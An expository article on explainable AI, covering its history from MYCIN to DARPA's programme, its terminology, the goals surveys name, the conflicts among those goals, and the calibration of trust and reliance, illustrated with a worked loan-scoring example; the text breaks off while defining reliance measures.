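# The goals of explainable AI: understanding, trust, control and better models

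## What explainable AI is and why it began

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It mainly studies black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of getting from one to the other they cannot follow. Hospitals, lenders and courts all use such models. A programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021 shaped much of the field's present agenda, but the wish for programs that can explain their advice goes back to the medical software of the 1970s. What counts as understandable depends on who is trying to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a broad survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), therefore defines an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its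 functioning clear to that audience.

### A model that scores loans

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. A training program, rather than a person, sets these numbers. It compares the model's output on past cases with what actually happened and adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce the error.

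Take a bank that wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Suppose it looks at three facts: the number of late payments (L), the applicant's debt ratio (D), and the average age of the applicant's credit accounts in years (A). It trains a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and gets the following (the numbers are invented):

score = 3 − 0.8 L − 3 D + 0.1 A

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

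This model's four parameters are 3, −0.8, −3 and 0.1. An applicant with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and accounts four years old on average gets a score of 3 − 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.3, which the second line converts to a probability of about 57%. The bank lends only at 70% or above, so it refuses. A loan officer can redo this sum on paper and see that late payments lowered the score by 1.6, debt lowered it by 1.5, and the age of the accounts raised it by 0.4.

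Real credit scoring is similar. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in twenty facts about each applicant and passes them through two layers of a hundred units each. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. A final unit combines the outputs of the second layer into a score. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and there are 12,301 of them, which is very few by current standards. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, deep networks of the image-recognition era have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Large language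 models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions.

The bank can print all 12,301 numbers in the network, but the printout would not help the loan officer much. In the old formula, a weight of −0.8 meant that each late payment lowered any applicant's score by 0.8. A weight in the network's second layer is harder to interpret because it multiplies the output of a unit that already mixes all twenty facts, and nobody assigned that unit a meaning. Training rewarded low error, which does not require any unit to match an idea such as "steady income". The weight's effect also changes from one applicant to the next, because a unit that outputs zero drops out of the sum. For any single applicant, the network reduces to a linear formula much like the old one. But each combination of active and inactive units gives its own formula, and a hundred units fed by twenty inputs can already form more than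 10^20 combinations.

### Opacity and its neighbours

Several other obstacles look like opacity from the outside, and they call for different remedies.

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A bank may refuse to show its formula to applicants or competitors, and publishing the formula would solve that problem. Publishing a neural network's weights would not help applicants understand it. A model can also be opaque because the person looking at it lacks training. An applicant who does not know what a logarithm is cannot follow a logistic regression, but a patient statistician could explain it in an afternoon. Neural networks are unusual because even the engineers who built them cannot explain them this way, since they cannot follow them either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is right that opacity depends on the person looking, and it lists developers, domain experts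 and non-expert users as separate cases.

Complexity is harder to separate from opacity. A lending manual of ten thousand rules is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but each rule means something, and a clerk with enough time could check any one of them. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. He calls it *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The manual is decomposable but not simulatable, and the bank's network is neither.

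A model's family doesn't determine whether it passes these tests. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list, or a deep enough decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models can also be hard to read. If the bank feeds its logistic regression heavily processed inputs that no loan officer recognises, the officer can't interpret the weights. Even with familiar inputs, a weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Whether a model is linear or a neural network is therefore a reasonable first guide to its transparency, but not a good way to define it.

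### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

Authors do not agree on the meaning of the words they most often use for what black-box models lack. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others use the two interchangeably.

Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything done to clarify how the model works. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper drawing on work with Canadian industry, associates interpretability with how a model functions internally and explainability with why it made a particular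 decision. These two accounts are roughly compatible, but *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) fits neither, because it defines interpretability by how well domain experts can understand a model's *outputs*. A loan officer can understand the output "refused" without knowing how the model produced it.

Practitioners also disagree about whether explainability and interpretability mean the same thing. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable, though 10 of the 15 also took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the one in the papers.

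It helps to keep one word for each of three different properties:

- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output by examining the model. A model simple or structured enough for people to read directly, like the four-parameter formula, is an *inherently interpretable model*.
- Explainability is broader. It is the degree to which someone can give understandable reasons for a model's behaviour by any means, including a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces for a model that already exists.
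- Transparency concerns the whole system and the organisation that runs it: what they disclose about the model, its data and its testing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses the word in this way, for a property of systems and their governance. Lipton uses it more narrowly, for an understanding of the model's mechanism.

By these definitions, the bank could be fully transparent about its network, publishing every weight and training record, and the network would still be uninterpretable. It might be explainable to some extent, however, and most XAI research is about explaining models like this.

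### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have invented a great many methods for explaining models, but most of what they produce falls into five kinds. For the refused applicant they would look like this:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share in the output. The simple formula yields such numbers directly (−1.6 for late payments, −1.5 for debt, +0.4 for the age of the accounts), whereas for the network a separate method has to estimate them.
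- A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Under the simple formula, a debt ratio of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would have lifted the applicant to 71% and secured the loan; so would one late payment fewer, and which of these changes is "smallest" depends on how one measures.
- An *example-based explanation* points to similar cases, such as past applicants whom the network scored alike. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes a medical version from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, which shows radiologists X-rays with and without a collapsed lung to account for the classification of a new one.
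- *Internal analysis* looks inside the network for units or patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as financial distress, and traces how they affect the score. The most ambitious form is *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal computations in order to say how they produce its behaviour.
- Some explanations consist of *the model's own words*. If the bank used a language model, it could ask for a written reason, or read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.

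An explanation of any of these kinds can be clear and persuasive but wrong about the model. Lipton raised this problem early for explanations in words. He describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game while another learned to produce the explanations that human players had given. He notes that such explanations may sound right without describing how the first model decides. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

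### From expert systems to learned models

Early AI programs had less trouble with faithfulness because their reasoning consisted of rules that people had written. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists. Under one of its rules, being gram-negative and a coccus (a round bacterium) counted as strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that an organism was *Neisseria*.

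MYCIN's explanation feature began almost by accident. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the system's developers, Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group then noticed that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into the WHY command and added a HOW command.

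*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation that shows how the WHY and HOW commands work. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. The user types HOW to find out how MYCIN established a fact it is using. For the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

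This worked because MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each, and because all its rules were built from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template. Each explanation was an English translation of the rule MYCIN was using. The developers later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a clinical advice system.

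MYCIN could print its rules faithfully, but it had no record of why they held, meaning the biology that connects a rule's conditions to its conclusion. This was a serious gap for students, who could not be expected to know the rules already. The developers also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the name "Explainable AI (XAI)" at least as early as 2004, and cites MYCIN as a model. The system was part of a training game for US Army company commanders. After a mission, players could click on a computer-controlled soldier and ask it about what its platoon was doing. Its designers worried that players who could not see how their orders led to the soldiers' behaviour would blame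 the software for a defeat.

By then AI was moving away from hand-written rules. According to DARPA, the early systems were too expensive to build and broke too easily in real conditions, while the methods that succeeded learned their own internal representations from data. A neural network's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 greatly sped up this shift. Neural networks had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command, because they had no rules to print. DARPA saw the explainability problem as partly a result of AI's success.

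### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), aimed to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These end users depend on a system's output but did not build the system. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous vehicle or aircraft in later missions.

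*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a slide deck by the programme's first manager, expresses the aim as six questions from a user. Two concern why the system made a particular decision and why it did not choose an alternative. The other four concern the system as a whole, covering when it works, when it fails, when it deserves trust, and how to correct a mistake.

Gunning illustrates the change he wanted with a picture of a cat. The system of 2017 outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The system he hoped for would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would point to a telling feature in the image. That explains the decision reasonably well, but one picture can't settle the questions about success, failure, trust and correction. Similarly, the refused applicant would learn little from the reason for one refusal about how often the bank's model is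 wrong.

DARPA proposed three technical strategies. *Deep explanation* meant changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, or training a second network to generate explanations. *Interpretable models* meant developing other techniques that learn models with a readable or causal structure, such as short lists of rules. *Model induction* meant experimenting on an existing model from the outside to infer a simpler approximation. Under these strategies, the bank could redesign its network, replace it with a readable model, or keep it and fit a simple formula to its answers on many slightly altered applications.

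For model induction, the call suggests that programs might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Plausibility is a much weaker standard than the one MYCIN had met, and Lipton warned in the same year that methods tuned to satisfy people could produce misleading explanations.

The three strategies rested on an assumed trade-off between performance and explainability, which DARPA called an "inherent tension". DARPA held that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that explainable ones, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The programme's well-known chart of this trade-off places a dozen or so techniques along the two axes, but Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional". The chart is based on expert opinion, not measurements, and other researchers dispute that the trade-off exists.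 DARPA wanted a portfolio of methods that balanced performance and explainability differently, so that developers could pick what their application needed. It did not mean to settle the dispute.

In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology. They also insist that an explanation's effectiveness must be measured by how it helps people, which requires experiments with human users. Gunning's plan for those experiments covered users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task and the appropriateness of their trust. It also listed users'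 ability to identify and correct the system's errors as "Extra Credit".

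## The goals the literature names, and for whom

Researchers outside DARPA's programme have given many other reasons for explaining a model, including scientific discovery and legal compliance. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and found almost no complete agreement on which goals an explainable model should serve. Some of this disagreement arises because different people need different things from an explanation. An engineer repairing a model, for example, has different needs from a person the model has rejected.

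### When accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a trained model by how often it is right on cases it has not seen before. Lipton concluded that people also ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective, such as a low error rate, does not match the real consequences of using it. For example, an employer that screens applicants by computer wants to hire productive staff ethically and legally, but training usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

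Lipton found five aims in the papers of the time: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Causality is the hope that a model's learned associations will suggest causes for scientists to test by experiment. Transferability means the model keeps working when conditions change, including when using the model changes them. Informativeness means the model gives a human decision-maker something useful beyond the bare output. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Lipton was least satisfied with trust, because if it only means confidence that a model performs well, high accuracy should be enough to justify it.

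In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) generalize the mismatch, arguing that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers tracking a missile may be uncertain where it is, but they can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. If a bank leaves fairness out of its objective, it has no comparable measure of what is missing, and more data about repayments will not provide one.

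"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes several ways in which a problem can be incompletely specified. Scientists want knowledge but cannot fully specify what would count as knowledge. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want fair decisions but have an idea of fairness too abstract to program. A medical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also compete in ways nobody has fully worked out.

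By the same argument, some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, because either the errors do little harm or people have studied the problem well enough to trust an imperfect system. Where explanation is needed, they claim only that it is one way to make the gaps visible. An explanation can show that the bank's model rewards old credit accounts, for example, but a person still has to recognise that this rule may disadvantage the young.

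### The lists and what they count

Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey of XAI gave four reasons for explaining a model: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover new knowledge. Later authors have not given the four equal weight. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most XAI research is meant to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified, and that control and improvement have tended to be secondary. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Goals of Interpretability* discusses justification, improvement and discovery but does not treat control as a separate goal.

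Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew up a longer list in 2019. They named nine goals, the main audiences for each and the works that pursue it. Counting those works gives the following:

| Goal | What it means | Main audiences | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem or the model's inner relations, to support decisions | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Knowing a model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
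| Accessibility | Letting non-technical people take part in developing a model | Product owners, managers, people affected | 31 |
| Confidence | Information about how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Exposing bias and allowing an ethical analysis | People affected, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected | 9 |
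| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, people affected | 8 |
| Causality | Finding relationships worth testing as causes | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Assessing what private data a model has captured | People affected, regulators | 1 |

The table cites 134 different works, many in several rows. About 83% appear under informativeness and only 7% under trustworthiness, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors call trustworthiness the primary aim of an explainable model.

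The lead of informativeness is less impressive than it looks, because almost any explanation method produces some information. Many of the works in that row turn a complex model into simpler rules so that people can see what it does. Calling this informativeness describes the method's output without specifying what anyone would do with it.

The low count for trust also depends on which papers the surveyors read. For *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) found more than a hundred publications that present XAI as indispensable for meeting people's needs, and sorted them under 29 goals. Their table lists 78 sources for trust, far more than for any other goal, and counts trustworthiness separately, with 13. The most likely explanation is that researchers who develop technical methods mostly promise information, while those who argue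 for the importance of the field mostly promise trust.

By 2026 the list had grown again. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, define 51 desiderata, or desirable properties. Some of the growth comes from splitting old goals into finer ones, and some from adding legal and administrative goals. Accountability, legal compliance, informed consent and continuous monitoring all have entries that the 2019 table lacked. The European Union's AI Act is one reason, and both of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples, human oversight and legal audits, refer to it. Other recent papers also give more attention to law and oversight. *XAI Desiderata* treats explainability as the foundation of oversight, and Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, present legal requirements for explanations alongside technical ones.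 For large language models, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists trust calibration, accountability and societal oversight.

People who use explanation methods in their work seem to care less about the law. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about their goals in a recent project, allowing them to choose several. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty to increase trust and eighteen to debug a model, while only three mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is too small to settle much, but the new legal goals may come more from scholars and legislators than from the people building systems.

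Zhang and colleagues also object to treating all these goals as equally basic. In their scheme, trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness. If an explanation misdescribes the bank's model, the bank can't use it to show who was responsible for a bad refusal. They separate goals by what would have to change to meet them. Fairness is a property of the model, so a clearer explanation screen won't make an unfair model fair. They admit that the scheme rests on their own judgement and hasn't been tested on a large scale.

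### From explanation to result

All these lists rest on a chain of assumptions that Langer and colleagues spell out. A method produces information about a system, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding helps bring about what the person wants. Langer and colleagues think every other benefit of explanation depends on understanding, whereas many authors treat understanding as one benefit among others.

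The chain can fail at the start if a method supplies false information or the wrong kind. For instance, a loan officer can't learn how often a model is wrong from its reasons for refusing one loan.

True and relevant information may still not lead to understanding. Technical detail that may help an expert developer can confuse a novice. Time pressure, a heavy workload and prior beliefs affect what a person takes from an explanation, and people can feel they understand a system when they don't. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which people relied on AI inappropriately because the explanations did not fit them, even though the underlying evidence was technically correct.

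Researchers can test this link by asking people to predict a model's output for a new case, say what would change the output, or draw how they think the system works. But these tests measure different abilities, and someone who can predict one decision may not know where the model fails. Speith and colleagues (2024) say the field has no clear account of what understanding an AI system means. A lawyer who demands understanding and an engineer who claims to provide it may mean different things.

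Authors most easily take for granted that understanding a system will lead to the result they want. Langer and colleagues point out that people who want a fair system want it to be fair and also want to be able to tell whether it is. Explanations can always help them tell. A regulator who learns that a model disadvantages young applicants knows that it is unfair, but it stays unfair until somebody changes it. Understanding a system better can even reduce people's trust in it, because they also learn more about its failures.

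If people understand a system and still lack what they wanted, a better explanation will not help. They need a different remedy, such as retraining the model or changing who has the authority to overrule it.

Not every goal seems to require understanding, though. A reassuring explanation may raise someone's trust even if they understand none of it, and a company might satisfy a disclosure rule with a notice that no customer reads. Lipton raised this worry about the European right to explanation, asking how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". Anyone who measures only trust or compliance will count such cases as successes.

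### One refusal, four explanations

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the people who need explanations into four groups. Developers know the technology well but often know little about the field where people will use it. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know their field well but often know little about the technology. Validators, such as auditors, know something about both, and the subjects of decisions may know little about either. Langer and colleagues also include deployers, the managers who decide to adopt a system. Both papers note that one person can hold several roles.

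The refused loan applicant in the earlier example has two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5, accounts that are four years old on average, and a 57% chance of repayment, below the 70% the bank requires. With the bank's simple formula, each of the four groups can get an exact answer to its question.

**The applicant.** According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the subject of a decision may ask whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. A counterfactual explanation answers the second question, but only if the applicant can act on it. The applicant can't undo the late payments. Waiting would eventually secure the loan, since older accounts raise the score, but it would take about five and a half years. The useful advice is to bring the debt ratio below about 0.32, which would secure the loan much sooner.

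**The loan officer** has to decide whether to accept the model's advice, and may know things the formula leaves out. Suppose one of the late payments happened because the bank mishandled a transfer. A feature attribution shows that the two late payments together lowered the score by 1.6. Removing one raises the probability of repayment to 75%, so the officer has a good reason to overrule the refusal.

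**The developer** is less interested in this applicant than in faults that affect many. Perhaps the bank's database stores a missing debt ratio as zero. If this applicant's ratio had been missing, their probability would have been 86% and the bank would have approved the loan. The developer can't detect this bug from a correct refusal, and needs to see how the model treats debt across thousands of applications, including the suspicious cluster at zero.

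**The regulator** wants to know whether the bank's decisions are lawful as a whole. The bank's rule may discriminate by age, because older people tend to have older accounts. Another applicant with the same late payments and debt, but accounts twenty years old on average, would get a probability of 87% and a loan. The first applicant's explanation includes the age of the accounts only as a small point in the applicant's favour, worth 0.4. To detect possible discrimination, the regulator has to compare groups of applicants and ask the bank to justify the rule.

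Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguish "inside" explanations, which experts seek for debugging and validation, from "outside" explanations, which society needs for confidence and compliance. They argue that XAI methods serve experts much better than they serve society. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports a similar complaint from workshop participants. One of them, a policymaker, found the technical community's definition of explainable machine learning unsettling because it was about exposing a model's inner workings without a clear objective.

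Researchers disagree about which method suits which person. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for operators and the common feature attribution methods for developers and validators. *Who Are You Explaining To?* says that clinicians, who are operators in this scheme, typically need to inspect feature contributions. The loan officer's case suggests that the task matters more than the job title. An officer needs the attribution when checking a file for mistakes and the counterfactual when advising the customer.

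### Goals that conflict

An explanation that serves one goal can damage another. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) describes a conflict between simplicity and completeness, where a method may accurately describe how a model reached its output but be incomprehensible to people who know little about AI. The bank could tell the applicant only the largest reason, the late payments. That would be short and true, but it would leave out the debt, which lowered the score almost as much and which the applicant can do something about. A complete account of the network with twenty inputs would be far longer, and few applicants would read it.

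Openness can also make a model easier to game. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Suppose the bank calculates the ratio as debt divided by credit limit, and the applicant owes $5,000 against a limit of $10,000. If another lender raises the limit to $16,000, the ratio falls to about 0.31 and the applicant just passes the 70% threshold, without being any better able to repay. Applicants can follow the bank's honest advice to lower the debt ratio by using this trick or by paying off debt. Instead of keeping the model secret, the bank could replace the ratio with a measure that improves only when people owe less. FICO and Experian, another credit-scoring company, even publish advice on raising one's score.

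Explaining a model can both protect and threaten privacy. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, people who cannot see what a model has stored in its internal representations may overlook a privacy breach. But outsiders who can explain a model's inner relations may learn about the people in its training data. Example-based explanations carry this risk, since a bank that justified a refusal by showing similar past applicants could expose those applicants' finances.

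Other conflicts arise because an explanation can benefit some people and disadvantage others. Langer and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates made the system seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. A regulator might welcome that result, but the company that had bought the system would not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can satisfy all the goals at once. They recommend choosing a few for a specific setting, working out what those depend on, and building for them.

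### Goals that few papers test

Most authors who claim these benefits have not checked whether explanations provide them. In Langer and colleagues' table, 67 of the 78 sources on trust did not investigate the claim empirically. Of the eleven that did, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Thirty-five sources say that explanations can help with legal compliance, but none of them tested this.

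Newer research has much the same problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each. Of these papers, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined an objective for explanation and only 11% included a user study. Yet 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical benefit. The percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

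Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described three kinds of test in 2017. A researcher could give loan officers real applications, with and without explanations, and compare their decisions. A cheaper option is to ask members of the public to predict the model's output from an explanation. The cheapest involves no participants and scores explanations by a formal measure, such as how few inputs they mention. Only the experiment with loan officers tests the goal itself. The other two are useful if their results match what happens in real decisions, and researchers have to establish that first. Liao, Zhang and colleagues see a related failing among algorithm researchers, who often ignore the different settings in which people will use explanations.

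One defence of the field is that methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, whereas XAI researchers have no such clear signal. They exempt research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding. Their reply is also weaker for debugging, because a developer who acts on an explanation can measure whether the model's errors fall. For trust, fairness and oversight, researchers would probably have to study the people involved to get such a signal.

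In their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 26 said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but only four had evaluated explanations with a user study. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of their main difficulties.

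## The view that explanations should make trust match reliability

The best reply to Lipton's doubt about trust as a goal is that accuracy is an average, while the person using the model has to decide one case at a time. Suppose the bank's network is right about 90% of applicants. A loan officer who is less accurate than the network, and knows nothing else about it, should accept every answer, including the wrong ones. An officer who overrules it at random on half the files will be right only half the time. To do better than 90%, an officer has to know which answers are doubtful, and the network's reasons might show that.

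Both mistakes are older than machine learning. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covers automated systems in general, calls it *misuse* when people rely on automation inappropriately and *disuse* when they reject its capabilities. Lee and See argue that trust matters because it guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. Simply raising trust would reduce disuse but increase misuse, so those who defend trust as a goal of XAI want *calibrated* trust, meaning trust that matches the system's capabilities.

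### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a bank customer who may distrust a human adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser and think this particular advice is wrong. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

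Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a *contract*, a specific behaviour that people expect of the model. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. The bank's network might be trustworthy for predicting repayment but not for treating age groups equally, so it makes little sense to ask whether the officer trusts it without saying for what. Trust also requires risk, so asking people in an experiment whether they trust an AI doesn't measure trust in this sense if its mistakes can't harm them.

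Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether changing the model's real ability would change the trust. In their example, users trust a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because well-funded developers tend to produce both. But these users would still trust the model if somebody sabotaged its predictions, so their trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A loan officer with this kind of trust is right to trust the model only by luck, and may no longer be right when a recession changes who repays.

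The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted, which a single questionnaire can't show.

Warranted trust can come from a model's record, just as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It can also come from the model's reasoning, just as patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Explanations are meant to supply the second kind of evidence, which Jacovi and colleagues call a source of *intrinsic* trust. To use that evidence, the user has to understand how the model actually reasons and already have some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree about an unfamiliar disease may be readable and still give a layperson no grounds for trusting it.

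Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the usual aim of XAI. They argue that explanations should make the model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. In each case, the contract should be stated and the resulting trust or distrust should be warranted. An explanation that leads a hospital to abandon a bad model succeeds by this standard.

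### How reasons could reveal mistakes

The most obvious way an explanation can calibrate trust is by exposing a bad reason for a model's output. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and the explanation highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has reason to doubt the diagnosis. The loan officer who noticed that the bank itself had caused a late payment used an explanation in this way.

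*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two reasons why this often fails. First, an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. In the paper's example, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Second, an AI can be right when its explanation is bad, and a user who notices the bad explanation may reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. People also tend to accept reasons that match their intuitions and explain away those that don't.

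An explanation can also show where a model is competent. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. Suppose it is correct for 90 of every 100 salaried applicants and only 10 of every 100 self-employed ones. If an explanation reveals that the model treats irregular income as a sign of default, an officer may work out where the errors lie. The model then becomes useful without becoming more accurate, because the officer can follow it for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others.

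This works only if the errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can detect purely random errors, so the best policy in that case would be to follow whichever is better on average, the human or the AI. Even when there is a pattern, users may not need explanations to find it, because they can also judge when to be careful from an accurate probability that each answer is correct. According to Fok and Weld, most experiments find that explanations help no more than simpler information such as the AI's confidence.

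Fok and Weld see the most promise in explanations that make an answer easy to check. For example, if an AI is asked whether a maze has a way through and only answers "yes", the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The task resembles the NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution seems to take very long but checking one is quick. The user can benefit even if the AI is usually wrong, because bad paths are easy to reject. However, rejecting a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

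Small changes to the task can remove the benefit of an explanation. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, showing a path to one exit gives the user little help. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

They go further and claim that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that the explanations allow such checks, and the experiments they tabulate fit this claim. The claim is hard to refute, though, because they treat checkability as a matter of degree. If an explanation helps, one can usually say it made checking a little easier. The claim is more useful as a warning about particular tasks. For example, no explanation of the bank's model lets an officer check today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years.

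### Two rates and a worked example

*Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One could measure it by counting how often people end up agreeing with right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes people whom the AI convinced with people who would have given the same answer anyway. They therefore have participants decide alone, see the advice and then decide again. Cases where the first decision matches the advice don't count, because nobody can tell whom the participant relied on. The remaining cases give two rates:

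- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps a correct answer ÷ cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

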